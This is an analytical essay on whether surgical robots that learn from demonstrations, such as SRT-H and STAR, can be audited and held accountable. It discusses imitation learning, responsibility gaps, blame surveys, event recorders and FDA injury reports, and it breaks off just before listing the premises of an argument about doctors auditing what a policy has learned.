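# Explainability for Surgical Robots That Learn: Accountability, Audit and the Detection of Errors

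## Surgical robots that learn from demonstrations

A surgical robot holds and moves instruments inside a patient's body. In most operations that use one, a surgeon controls every movement from a console. Research groups have also begun to build robots that carry out steps of an operation on their own, after training on recordings of people performing the same steps. The training produces a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Nobody can tell by reading these numbers what, if anything, the network has learned about anatomy.

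Explainability is the degree to which people can find out why an AI system produced a given output. In *At the cutting edge*, a review of autonomous surgery, Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025) ask industry to prioritise explainability because surgeons will need to trust these machines. They also ask whether the manufacturer, the hospital or the surgeon is accountable for a robot's error. A stronger demand is that clinicians should be able to audit what such a robot has learned and correct any errors in it. Whether that is feasible depends a good deal on how the robots work.

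Gallbladder removal, or cholecystectomy, is a useful example. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of these operations at over 750,000 a year in the United States. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon must first clip and cut two tubes: the cystic duct, which carries bile in and out of the gallbladder, and the cystic artery, which supplies it with blood. The cystic duct joins the common bile duct, a larger tube that carries bile from the liver to the intestine. The two ducts lie close together and can look alike, especially when the tissue is inflamed. If the surgeon clips the common bile duct by mistake, bile can't drain from the liver. If the surgeon also cuts it, the patient has a severe injury that usually requires major surgery to repair. To avoid this, surgeons first clear away the surrounding tissue until they can clearly see the cystic duct and artery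 entering the gallbladder, a stage they call the critical view of safety.

### Copying, planning and learning

Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci is a teleoperated robot. Its instruments reproduce the surgeon's hand movements at the console, and the surgeon alone controls the motion (Rivero-Moreno, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024, *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*). Surgeons performed about 3.15 million procedures with da Vinci robots in 2025 (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*). If a da Vinci clips the wrong duct, colleagues can ask the surgeon why she chose it.

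The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) stitches together two cut ends of bowel by following a computed plan that a surgeon has approved. The surgeon first exposes the tissue edges by hand, and the software then uses the thickness and structure of the tissue to calculate where each stitch should go. Khanna and colleagues explain that the surgeon selects among the suture plans, can modify them, and starts the robot. Near-infrared markers let the cameras track the tissue as it shifts, the arms move in time with the patient's breathing, and a force sensor helps keep the thread at the right tension. If the tissue deforms or moves beyond a set threshold, the system prompts the operator to decide whether a new plan is needed. In plastic models and live pigs, the joins were comparable to those that surgeons made by hand with keyhole instruments.

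STAR is comparatively easy to scrutinize because it produces a plan before the needle moves, so a surgeon can look at a proposed stitch and reject it. Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical WAM*, describe the design as a combination of explicit perception, tracking, planning and control, so an engineer can examine each part separately. The transparency is incomplete, though, because a neural network finds the suture targets in the camera image, and the surgeon sees only its output, in the form of a plan to check.

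SRT-H, the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, runs a learned policy, which is a trained function that turns what the robot observes (camera images, arm positions) into its next movements. Axel Krieger's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, which had also worked on STAR, published SRT-H in *Science Robotics* in July 2025. SRT-H takes in images, outputs a couple of seconds of movement, and repeats, so it never computes a path that a surgeon could approve beforehand. A November 2025 interview with Krieger in Medical Design Briefs calls SRT-H "STAR" throughout.

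### How imitation learning works

Imitation learning means training a policy to reproduce the movements that human operators made in recorded demonstrations. An operator drives the robot from a console while a computer stores the camera images and the position of every arm, 30 times a second in the recordings of Hansen and colleagues. Software then pairs what the cameras showed at each moment with what the instruments did next. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SurgVIL*, who trained policies for the da Vinci, write the function that the network has to learn in roughly this form:

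*â*ₜ = *f*_θ(*I*ᵉₜ, *I*ʷₜ, *l*ₜ), with *â*ₜ = [Δ*p*ₜ, Δ*q*ₜ, *g*ₜ]

Here *I*ᵉ is the image from the endoscope (the camera inside the body), *I*ʷ is the image from a small camera near the instrument's wrist, and *l* is a label naming the task. The policy *f*, with parameters θ, returns a displacement Δ*p* of the instrument tip, a rotation Δ*q* and an opening angle *g* for the jaws. During training, a computer repeatedly compares the policy's predictions with what the human operator did, across the whole collection, and adjusts θ to reduce the difference. In operation, the policy receives new images and outputs a short sequence of movements, then repeats the process once the arms have executed some of them.

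This procedure never records the reasons for an operator's movements. An operator may have steered left because a tube looked fragile, but the recording contains only the steering. Training rewards any pattern in the images that predicts the movement, whether or not it is sensible. For example, Yee and colleagues withheld the current opening of the instrument's jaws from their policy, because a policy that receives it learns to keep closing the jaws whenever they are already closed. This is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason that does not hold in practice. The engineers could anticipate this shortcut, but a policy may contain others that nobody has thought of.

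A policy of this sort is an opaque model, meaning that a person cannot follow how it gets from input to output, even with full access to its parameters. An interpretable model, such as a set of written rules, is simple or structured enough for a person to follow how it works. A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces afterwards.

A learned policy's mistakes can also compound, because each one changes what the camera shows next, whereas an ordinary image classifier's mistake on one X-ray has no effect on the next X-ray. If the clip applier ends up two millimetres to the right of where any operator would have put it, the next image differs slightly from everything in the demonstrations, the next prediction is somewhat less reliable, and the instrument can drift further. Demonstrations that contain only good executions offer little help,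 because competent operators seldom got into that position and so seldom showed how to recover from it.

The Johns Hopkins group points out in *SRT-H* (2025) that procedures with more tasks are more likely to fail, because every task has to succeed. If each of 17 tasks succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence succeeds about 84% of the time. At 95% per task, it succeeds about 42% of the time.

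A policy can fail from the start when the scene is unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues note that a policy trained only on phantoms (artificial organs) may do well on the same phantom but fail once the background, the tissue's appearance or the target's layout changes. To test this, they had robots pick up a needle from a practice pad, from pig liver, and from chicken breast covered in fake blood. Adding videos of real operations to the training data substantially improved results on real tissue. More varied data is therefore part of the remedy, although no dataset will include every patient.

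### SRT-H and the gallbladder trials

SRT-H divides the work between two networks. The upper network takes recent endoscope images and outputs a sub-task instruction, a short phrase naming the step the robot is carrying out, such as "clip the duct". The lower network turns that phrase and the camera images into movement. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a newsletter summary of the *Science Robotics* paper, the upper network processes the five latest endoscope frames every three seconds, and the lower network generates about two seconds of motion at a time.

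The upper network also outputs a corrective instruction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a true-or-false correction flag. When the flag is true, the lower network receives the corrective instruction instead of the sub-task instruction.

To teach the lower network what to do with corrections, the team deliberately recorded failures. An operator would misplace the instruments, with the grasper off target or the clip applier misaligned, and then demonstrate the recovery. This addresses the drift problem by putting off-course images and the way back into the training data. It covers the mistakes that the team foresaw, and Krieger told Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that anticipating how the robot might fail was probably the most complex part of the work. The upper network also learned from spoken corrections. During training, the system announced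 its next step, a person could overrule it ("No, clip the duct first" is Krieger's example in Medical Design Briefs), and the correction went back into the training.

Hansen and colleagues describe the training data in detail. The recordings come from 34 pig gallbladders, still attached to the liver but outside the animal's body, and cover 17 tasks: grasp the gallbladder, put three clips on one tube and cut it, do the same to the other tube, and return to a home position after each clip and each cut. There are about 13,188 normal demonstrations and 5,155 recoveries, some 20 hours in all, which comes to roughly four seconds apiece. (The newsletter summary gives 17 hours and 16,000 sequences, and nothing in either account settles the difference.)

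According to the dataset paper, the people who demonstrated the procedure for SRT-H were two research assistants without clinical positions, not surgeons as The Robot Report and other press accounts have said. A surgical resident had trained them, and one of the two recorded about 94% of the demonstrations. To reuse each specimen many times, the assistants worked with clips that did not lock and stopped the scissors short of closing, so they did real clipping and cutting only in the last repetition on each tube. People had dissected the tissue to the critical view of safety beforehand. They excluded about one specimen in ten because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that branched or crossed the duct.

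The team then tested SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders not used in its training. It completed all 17 tasks on all eight without a human taking over, though people still loaded new clips and swapped the instruments, which is normally a nurse's job. According to ZME Science, the robot corrected itself about six times per procedure on average, so the eight successes include about fifty small errors and recoveries. The project page has videos of some of them: a grasper misses the gallbladder, a clip applier overshoots, and in one case the applier reaches for both tubes at once before a corrective instruction redirects it to one.

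In a small comparison, the robot moved more smoothly than one expert surgeon but was about 41% slower. Krieger says his team ran it slowly so they could step in.

Eight successes in eight operations are weaker evidence than "100% success" suggests, since a robot that failed in three operations out of ten would still get through eight in a row about once in seventeen attempts. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* also reports lower figures for the system's components. The upper network picked the right next step 97% of the time, the right value of the flag 95% of the time, and the right corrective instruction, out of 18 possible kinds of motion, 70% of the time. With one prediction every three seconds, a 97% rate would mean a wrong instruction about every 100 seconds, if the rate held during an operation and the errors were evenly spaced. The procedures succeeded anyway, presumably because the next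 prediction arrived before a wrong one could do much harm. A new prediction can redirect a clip applier that is still approaching its target, but it cannot undo a cut.

The trials provide even less evidence about the injury described above. In the dataset, the target of the first three clips is the "left tube (typically the cystic duct)", a name based on its position in the picture. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study that scores surgical policies on computer-generated video, counts the first clip as a success if the applier closes around the left tube, the clip stays on when the jaws open, and the arms withdraw and ease the tension. A robot can meet all these conditions without any representation of what a cystic duct is.

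When the tissue is carefully dissected, two tubes are in view and unusual specimens are excluded, a policy that had learned to recognise the duct and one that had learned to go left would move in nearly the same way, so a success rate cannot distinguish them. Chen and colleagues came closer to testing the difference by running their cutting policies on gallbladders in which the duct and the artery had swapped positions or the dissection was incomplete. Neither setup tests whether a policy would confuse the cystic duct with the common bile duct. In the Johns Hopkins specimens, the cystic duct ended in an opening that the team clamped to keep the bile in, so the common bile duct seems to have been absent.

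### Levels of autonomy and the state of the technology

Surgeons and engineers grade surgical robots on a scale from 0 to 5 that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2017. The table takes its definitions from Rivero-Moreno and colleagues and its counts from Khanna and colleagues, who drew on a 2024 systematic review of robots approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

| Level | What the robot does | Example | FDA-approved systems |
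|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reproduces the surgeon's movements | da Vinci, as approved in 2000 | No count given |
| 1 | Guides or limits the surgeon's movements | Active limits on where an instrument can go | The vast majority |
| 2 | Takes over a particular task on the surgeon's instructions | Senhance, whose camera follows the surgeon's eyes | Four |
| 3 | Plans and carries out a task under supervision | AquaBeam (prostate); STAR in research | Three |
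| 4 | Makes, executes and revises a plan for an intervention, with a surgeon overseeing | None in clinical use | None |
| 5 | Operates without human help | None | None |

These grades are imprecise. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, places most commercial systems at level 0, whereas Khanna and colleagues place them at level 1. Rivero-Moreno and colleagues list the da Vinci at level 0 for its approval in 2000 and at level 2 for its first tongue-base operations in 2005, although it was a teleoperated robot both times. The reviews do agree that very few robots in clinical use act on tissue autonomously.

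The scale also measures only how much the surgeon hands over to the robot. AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue, is at level 3, but the surgeon draws the contours and sets the depth and angle of the cut beforehand, and the machine cannot go outside them. A learned policy could be at the same level without any such drawing that people could consult. Approval based on level alone would not account for this difference.

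In late 2026, most robots in ordinary clinical use are teleoperated or give the surgeon limited assistance. A few execute preset plans, mainly on bone and other hard tissue. TSolution One, for example, carves bone for hip and knee replacements along a predetermined path and cannot tell one type of tissue from another. Automation is advancing faster in camera control than in cutting. Krieger said in July 2025 that the FDA had recently approved a camera system that follows the operation by itself, and *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* reports autonomous camera control throughout complete soft-tissue operations in living subjects.

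Learned policies that handle tissue remain experimental. The May 2026 review *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* still classes SRT-H as work on pig tissue outside the body. In November 2025, Krieger said live-animal studies were the next step and, if those succeeded, patient trials would follow. He described a supervising surgeon who stays in the room throughout, watches the robot carry out a task on its own, and can stop it or take over. Other groups are at an earlier stage. The best version of Bao and colleagues' policy succeeded in 77.8% of attempts across four simulated tasks, up from 63.5% without extra training on video.

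Robots have used learned policies to operate on live animals. Yee and colleagues cite earlier work in which robots running policies trained in simulation held tissue back, picked up gauze and placed clips in a living animal. For their own study in September 2026, they fitted sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments, recorded 849 usable demonstrations of appendix removal in four live rabbits, and trained a policy on them. Two robot arms running the policy then operated on four other live rabbits, using an electrosurgical instrument, which cuts with electric current, and completed the operation in three.

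The surgeon had to press a key to indicate the phase of the operation to the policy, because the separate network meant to identify the phase from video failed on images from the endoscope used that day. The current could flow only if five conditions were met, one of which was an interlock controlled by the operator.

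## Accountability as giving an account of one's actions

A surgeon who clips the wrong duct while operating with a da Vinci robot can answer questions about it from colleagues, the patient or a court. If a robot running a learned policy places the same clip, it is much less clear who could answer those questions.

*Legal, regulatory, and ethical frameworks for development of standards in artificial intelligence* (O'Sullivan, Nevejans et al., 2019) divides responsibility for surgical robots into accountability, liability and culpability. Accountability is a system's capacity to explain its actions. Liability is the duty to compensate someone for harm. Under the rules the paper describes, it falls on the manufacturer if the robot was defective, on the operator if she misused it or made a medical error, or on whoever maintained it if poor maintenance caused the failure. Culpability is guilt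 that deserves punishment, and it requires that a person either chose the harmful act or did not take the trouble to avoid it. A robot can't pay damages and has no free will or conscience, so the paper assigns liability and culpability to people and only accountability to the machine.

O'Sullivan and colleagues write that accountability is in one sense simple to achieve, because the robot only has to provide a record of its inputs, internal state and outputs. But such a record is not an explanation. If a log shows that the clip applier closed around the left tube four minutes into the operation, with a clear camera view, a reader knows what the robot did but not why it clipped that tube. They concede this later in the paper, when they discuss recorders, so it is best to treat their definition and their remedy separately.

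They give two reasons for wanting an account of a decision: to improve the system and to find out why harm occurred. An account that serves one purpose may not serve the other. The SRT-H team needed to know where the policy might go wrong, but not why, to record its demonstrations of recovery. A patient with an injured bile duct gains nothing from retraining and wants to know why the robot placed one particular clip where it did.

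O'Sullivan and colleagues want to explain harm, which leads them to say that accountability is "a prerequisite for liability". They argue that modern societies deal with liability through insurance, which depends on compliance and on auditing actions, so someone has to be able to say what was done.

Where compensation depends on fault, it plausibly requires an account of what someone did. *Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra's thesis mainly on diagnostic and treatment-recommending models, uses medical negligence in the UK as its main example. The patient has to show that the clinician fell below the expected standard of care, and expert witnesses can hardly judge this without knowing what the clinician did and why. But some compensation does not depend on fault. Under strict liability, a defendant who behaved reasonably may still have to pay, and New Zealand and Sweden compensate injured patients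 without requiring proof of negligence. In these cases, a patient can be compensated without anyone having justified their actions.

Even then, someone usually has to show that the treatment or product caused the injury, which requires some record of events. So O'Sullivan and colleagues' claim is mostly true if "accountability" means a record of what happened. If it means an explanation of why it happened, the claim is true only of fault-based liability.

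### Who answers, and to whom

O'Sullivan and colleagues treat accountability as a property of the robot, whereas the political scientist Mark Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. In the version Mishra quotes, the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Being accountable in this sense means being able and obliged to give an account of one's actions to someone entitled to ask for it.

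The two definitions can classify the same case differently. If a robot writes an excellent explanation of every movement into a file that nobody has the right to open, it is accountable under O'Sullivan and colleagues' definition but not under Bovens's. If a robot explains nothing, but the hospital must answer to an inspector for everything the robot does and can lose its licence, there is accountability in Bovens's sense, though the hospital might struggle to give a good account.

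After a surgical injury, several forums may seek an explanation, for different reasons. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, list the groups that may want a learned system's output explained. Accident investigators want to prevent a recurrence and courts want to determine who is liable. These aims correspond to the two reasons that O'Sullivan and colleagues give. The list also includes regulators, insurers and the people directly affected. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argued in 2020 that whoever uses an AI system owes reasons to the people it affects, whether or not anyone is looking for someone to blame.

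The robot itself does not fit the role of actor, because nobody can ask SRT-H a follow-up question and no sanction would make any difference to it. Its sub-task instructions, such as "clip the duct", name a step without giving a reason for it, although they can look like a commentary on its own work. The instruction would be the same whether the clip applier then went to the right tube or the wrong one.

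Moral philosophers have a narrower notion, answerability. In David Shoemaker's account, which Mishra summarises, an agent is answerable for an action if she owes a justification of it in terms of her own judgments and reasons. Shoemaker distinguishes this from two other senses of responsibility, that the action reflects the agent's own values and will, and that others may blame or punish her for it. When colleagues ask a surgeon why she clipped a particular tube, they want to know her reasons for clipping it. Nobody has shown that anything in SRT-H's parameters serves as a reason for clipping one tube rather than another.

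A surgeon's explanation of her own error may well be partly invention. Mishra argues that it is unclear how well the reasoning doctors report matches the reasoning they used, and that seems right. But unlike a log, a surgeon's explanation commits her to something. Her colleagues can compare it with the video, ask why she didn't dissect further, and hold her to the answer.

For now, a robot can only supply material for an account that a person gives, most obviously the supervising surgeon. Mishra argues that a model's opacity need not weaken accountability, because the medical profession could adopt new standards of care. The opposing argument, as he reconstructs it, is that opacity leaves the clinician unable to give an account, because nobody can follow the model's reasoning, existing standards require access to the reasoning behind a medical decision, and nobody can judge whether the clinician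 acted well where no standard applies. Mishra accepts that current standards sometimes require this access. In his example, a model flags a probable stroke on a brain scan. An expert witness may be unable to retrace the model's reasoning, but she can ask whether the doctor gave its output the right weight, given its past accuracy and stated confidence.

This argument about diagnostic AI applies only partly to surgical robots. A supervising surgeon could say that she used the robot on the kind of patient for whom its makers had tested it, that it had a known success rate, and that she watched throughout and was ready to take over. That would be a real account of her conduct. At present, however, SRT-H's known success rate comes from eight successes on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, and no responsible body of surgeons could base a standard on that. Such an account also covers only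 her decision to rely on the robot, so a patient may accept it and still want to know why the robot placed the clip where it did.

*Artificial intelligence, machine learning and health systems* (Panch, Szolovits and Atun, 2018) reports the view of a working group at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The group thought that statistical evidence from trials may provide enough accountability for well-defined problems. It thought an explanation was necessary in clinical practice, where the objectives are not always clear and outside factors often intrude, and it would expect one from an AI system wherever people would expect one from a human decision-maker. Clipping a duct falls between these cases, because the objective is clear but inflammation and unusual anatomy are the sort of outside factors the group had in mind.

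According to O'Sullivan and colleagues, engineers tend to say that some unexplained failures are tolerable if the machine does better than people on average. O'Sullivan and colleagues doubt that surgery's legal and professional culture will accept this. They also raise the harder problem that a robot could do better in most cases and still hurt a subset of patients who would have been safer with a surgeon. An average would conceal this harm, and a patient in the subset would have good reason to ask why anyone had used the robot on her.

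### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines leave a responsibility gap. His reasoning, as both Mishra and O'Sullivan et al. describe it, is roughly that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it. A machine that learns may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could control or predict. Matthias concludes that such machines will cause some harms for which nobody is responsible.

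O'Sullivan and colleagues reject this on two grounds. The first is that truly unpredictable behaviour would require a break with the robot's original programming, and examples are hard to find. A care robot that gives a hundred times the recommended dose is behaving abnormally but still doing the kind of thing its designers built it to do, whereas it would be unpredictable if the robot announced that it would rather be a poet. Similarly, some moves by the Go program AlphaGo astonished experts, but everyone could predict that it would make moves that helped it win.

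A defender of Matthias might reply that this doesn't affect the argument. On this view, it was entirely predictable that SRT-H would put clips on tubes, but what matters to the patient is which tube it clips, and prediction fails at that level. O'Sullivan and colleagues partly concede this when they say that a lot depends on the level of analysis.

Their stronger objection is that a robot whose behaviour is so unpredictable that it injures people is not safe enough, and that the unpredictability is itself evidence of a defect for which a court can hold someone liable. This would get the patient compensated, but it would not restore control or foresight to anyone. Whether it closes the gap therefore depends on whether one thinks the problem is unpaid damages or the absence of anyone to blame.

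Mishra also distinguishes weak from strong responsibility gaps, which helps with actual cases. In a weak gap, everyone followed the standards of the day and a patient was still harmed, but better standards could have prevented it. In a strong gap, even ideal standards would not have prevented the harm. Suppose a later version of SRT-H injures a patient whose cystic artery branches in an unusual way. Nobody could have predicted the exact movement, but the developers had deliberately left abnormal anatomy out of the training data. They would have to say whether they warned hospitals, and the hospital would have to say whether it checked. If there is a gap here at all, it is a weak one. A strong gap would need something like a clip on the wrong duct even though the patient had ordinary anatomy, the robot was thoroughly tested and the surgeon was attentive.

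Mishra thinks it would be backwards to insist on closing a strong gap if that made outcomes worse for patients overall, and he points out that no-fault compensation would at least pay injured patients. He accepts that gaps may encourage carelessness, and that it would be objectionable if the harms for which nobody answers fell mostly on one group of patients.

The example of the unusual artery depends on decisions that people made long before the operation, and McDermid and colleagues want developers to account for those decisions. They argue that methods for explaining AI describe what a model does and may help to show how it produced an output, but don't justify that output. If such a method showed that a network gave great weight to one feature, explaining why would require examining the training, which people designed. In their view, the people who made decisions during development remain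 answerable for them, including decisions about how to collect and prepare the data and which kinds of error to accept in order to reduce others.

SRT-H's developers decided who would demonstrate the procedure, how realistic the clipping would be, and how to label the first target. They presumably had sensible reasons for each choice, and could explain them to an inspector without any new technique for looking inside a neural network. This account would show whether the developers were careful, but not whether the label or the position of the tubes in the recordings led the policy to choose the left tube. An inspector who suspected either cause would need tests to confirm it.

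### Who gets the blame

The researcher Madeleine Elish argued that when people and machines run a complex system together, the nearest human may take the blame for a failure they had little control over. She coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for this, because the human protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, just as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash.

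A supervising surgeon could easily end up in this position. She can stop the robot, so it will seem natural to ask why she didn't. But SRT-H commits to about two seconds of movement at a time, and if the applier is heading for the wrong tube, she has to notice, decide and act before the jaws close. O'Sullivan and colleagues raise the possibility that a human could be present only to bear responsibility, without being needed for the surgery. They suggest that there may then be no justification for taking control of the robot away from her.

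Jamjoom, Jamjoom and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma*, investigated whom the public would blame when a patient is harmed. Their iRobotSurgeon survey ran online through 2020 and drew 2,191 complete responses from 78 countries. Respondents read five short stories in which a patient comes to harm and chose whether the surgeon, the manufacturer, the hospital or someone else was most responsible. The robot generally made more of the decisions from one story to the next.

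| Scenario | What happens | Party blamed most often | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A patient bleeds badly during a remote operation, and the surgeon at the controls cannot stop it | Surgeon at the controls | 67.6% |
| 2 | A robotic telescope malfunctions and misinforms the surgeon about the position of a blood vessel | Manufacturer | 69.6% |
| 3 | A robot puts a spinal screw in the wrong place, although the surgeon programmed it correctly | Manufacturer | 63.4% |
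| 4 | A robot replaces a hip as planned under a surgeon's supervision, but the patient's pain gets worse | Surgeon | 45.6% |
| 5 | A robot performing a cancer operation that it devised cannot manage a complication | Manufacturer | 36.7% |

In the last scenario, 33.4% blamed the surgeon and 23.3% the hospital, so respondents did not agree on who was to blame. Jamjoom and colleagues conclude that people blame surgeons even for decisions in which the surgeons had no role, and they take this as support for Elish. The scenarios don't fully support this conclusion. In scenario 4 the surgeon had recommended the hip replacement and supervised it, and in scenario 5 she had referred the patient for the robot's operation. Respondents may have blamed her for these actions.

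Scenario 3 seems to me the better evidence, though the paper hardly discusses it as such. In the story, an investigation found that the surgeon's programming was correct, yet the paper's totals imply that about 24% of respondents held her most responsible. Some may have thought that she should have spotted the misplaced screw because she was supervising, but nothing in the story suggests that she could have.

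The scenarios also differ in more than the robot's autonomy. In scenarios 2 and 3 the machine failed, while in scenario 4 the operation was a technical success and it is not obvious that anyone made a mistake. Scenario 4 accounts for over half of all the answers naming "another party". Across all scenarios, 38% of the people who gave that answer commented that nobody was responsible, about 20% that more than one party was, and about 15% that they needed more information. Respondents could choose only one party, and the sample was not representative. Jamjoom and colleagues recruited through social networks and by paying people a dollar on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and their sample had too many men, medical workers and highly educated people. Health workers were more inclined than others to blame the surgeon.

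The survey's most useful detail for a learned policy is in scenario 3. The investigators could clear the surgeon because she had given the robot a plan, which they could compare with where the screw went. A surgeon who supervises SRT-H has no such plan.

Evidence from outside surgery is consistent with Elish's argument. Jamjoom and colleagues cite a study of semi-autonomous cars in which Awad and colleagues found that people blame the driver more than the car when both make an error. They also cite a 2006 experiment in which Kim and Hinds found that people blamed the humans involved less when an autonomous robot was more transparent about its decisions. If that holds in the operating room, surgeons have a personal interest in robots that leave good evidence behind.

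Khullar and colleagues surveyed the American public and physicians about AI that assists clinicians, rather than robots that operate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66.0% of the public and 57.3% of the physicians surveyed held the clinician responsible for an AI-assisted error. Physicians were more likely than the public to blame the vendor (43.8% against 32.9%) and the health-care organisation (29.2% against 22.6%). The percentages add up to more than 100, so respondents could evidently name more than one party, which may give a truer picture than the forced choice in iRobotSurgeon.

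Leivaditis and colleagues warn against making the surgeon a "liability sink" for failures she could not meaningfully control. They propose specifying in advance who answers for what. The surgeon answers for deciding whether the system suits the patient, recognising unsafe output and overriding it. The maker answers for design, testing, warnings and updates, and the hospital for checking the system locally, tracking software versions and responding to incidents. Surgeons seem open to such a division. In six focus groups that Leivaditis and colleagues describe, 18 European and American surgeons accepted that they remain responsible when they use AI, but stressed governance and were unsure how far manufacturers would be liable. The scheme works only if people have a record from which they can tell afterwards whose part of it failed.

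### What a recorder can establish

A recorder logs a robot's inputs, internal states and outputs for later review. In aviation people call it a black box, but that phrase can also mean an opaque model. In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that all robots should carry an "ethical black box" that would continuously log sensor data and the robot's internal status, much as a flight data recorder does. They expected it to be critical for discovering how and why a robot had caused an accident.

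For SRT-H, a useful recorder would store the camera images, the arm positions, each sub-task instruction, the correction flag and any corrective instruction, the movements the lower network requested and those the arms made. It would also need a copy of the parameters in use and the exact time anyone pressed stop. With these records, investigators could put the events in order and narrow down the fault. If the upper network produced "clip the artery" when the next step was to clip the duct, the mistake began there. If the instruction was right but the requested movement led to the wrong tube, it began in the lower network. If the requested movement was right but the arm went elsewhere, the investigators should look at the motors and cables. The recorded times would show how long the supervising surgeon had between the first visible sign of trouble and the closing of the jaws, which could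 protect her from undeserved blame or confirm that she was not watching.

Investigators could also run a replay by feeding the stored images to the stored policy and checking that it requests the same movements. If the software uses random numbers, the recorder has to save those too. A mismatch would suggest that something else had interfered, such as a hardware fault or a change to the software. O'Sullivan and colleagues also mention that an attacker could tamper with what the robot senses. A replay would be less help in that case, since the policy would respond to the falsified images just as it did before. A replay also cannot reproduce the tissue's response, so once the policy requests a different movement, the stored images no longer show what the camera would have seen next.

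Investigators could not learn from a replay why the policy responds to those images with that movement. Repeating the error a hundred times would only make them certain that the policy produces it.

O'Sullivan and colleagues develop this point in response to Decker's 2014 suggestion that a recorder could log the changes that learning makes to a robot and so keep the robot "always understandable", which they call perhaps overly optimistic. Reconstructing what caused the robot's behaviour may require a read-out of its internal states, but for a sufficiently complex system the read-out may not be enough. Stored snapshots may only allow engineers to recreate the system's states, without adequately understanding what caused the behaviour. Decker is still right that a log would help, because if a robot's parameters change between operations, people need to know which version was running, and they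 could find this in the log.

By contrast, O'Sullivan and colleagues think a recorder may be enough for STAR. One of them, Simon Leonard, had helped develop STAR, so he knew how it worked but was not a neutral judge. The table applies their argument to the two robots.

| What investigators might ask | STAR | SRT-H |
|---|---|---|
| What did the robot do, and in what order? | The log shows this | The log shows this |
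| What was it supposed to do? | Compare the approved suture plan | Compare the sub-task instruction; there is no planned path |
| Did the arms make the requested movement? | Compare request and movement | Compare request and movement |
| Would the same input lead to the same output? | Run a replay | Run a replay |
| Why did the instrument go to that spot? | Trace it through the planning rules to the target | The log gives no answer |

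The distinction makes more sense when applied to the parts of a robot than to whole robots. In the version of STAR that uses a neural network to find suture targets, engineers could trace a bad stitch back to a bad target, but they would then have the same difficulty as with SRT-H in explaining why the network put the target there. In a system with several separate parts, a recorder can show which part failed, but whether it can also show why depends on the kind of part. SRT-H has two large learned parts, so there are few points at which engineers can inspect how it works.

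Logging is still worthwhile. O'Sullivan and colleagues cite an argument by Wachter and colleagues that developers can build in the logging of inputs, states and outputs from the start, without waiting for the debate about explaining AI to end. Logging would also spare manufacturers from publishing trade secrets, although an investigator would still need access to the policy to run a replay.

### Reports of injuries

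For now, anyone studying how such devices fail in practice has to rely on the adverse-event reports that manufacturers, hospitals and others send to the FDA. O'Sullivan and colleagues remark that the FDA's database contains an alarming number of medical robot failures. These robots did not run learned policies, but there are reports on a device that gives surgeons AI-based guidance.

TruDi is a navigation system for sinus surgery, not a robot. The surgeon holds the instruments, and a screen shows where they are inside the patient's head. TruDi's maker, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning in 2021. Reuters investigated the system in early 2026, and Vice's *AI-Powered Tools in the Operating Room Is Probably a Bad Idea* summarises the findings. Before the 2021 change, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. By late 2025 it had received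 at least 100 more reports, with at least ten injured patients. Many of the reports alleged that the system had misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. Cerebrospinal fluid leaked from one patient's nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull, and two patients, who are suing in Texas, had strokes after damage to an artery.

The rise from eight reports to a hundred is weak evidence against the AI. The periods are roughly comparable in length, about three years before the change and four after it, but the summaries don't give the number of operations in either. Prothom Alo's *অস্ত্রোপচারে এআই*, a Bengali account of the same investigation, adds that FDA reports may be incomplete and are not meant to determine causes, and that Reuters could not verify the claims in the lawsuits.

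The complaints also do not fit what the AI is supposed to do. According to RBC's *Reuters описал опасности ИИ, помогающего хирургам при операциях*, a Russian summary, TruDi uses AI to calculate the shortest permissible route to a target and to mark out anatomical structures. Most of the complaints, however, concern the displayed position of an instrument. That error could come from the AI, but it could equally come from the tracking equipment or a poor match between the scan and the patient's head.

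The wider figures have the same weakness. RBC gives at least 1,400 FDA reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the agency's list of AI-equipped products, and 115 of those reports mentioned a problem with software or algorithms. That share, about 8%, could be too low or too high, because a surgeon who sees a wrong position on a screen usually cannot tell which component produced it.

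Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says that the reports show only that TruDi was in use when something went wrong, and that there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury. The allegation closely resembles the second iRobotSurgeon scenario, in which nearly 70% of respondents blamed the manufacturer. But Jamjoom and colleagues told their respondents that the telescope had malfunctioned, whereas the patients in Texas have to prove a malfunction. A log of what the screen displayed, matched in time with the video from the endoscope, could do much to establish whether the surgeon had wrong information. Someone would also have to examine the software to show that the AI was the source of that information.

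## The argument that doctors should be able to audit what was learned

After an injury, investigators search a robot's records for a fault that has already hurt someone. People who want explainable robots hope that clinicians could find the fault sooner, by examining what a policy has learned before it operates on a patient. Their argument has four premises:
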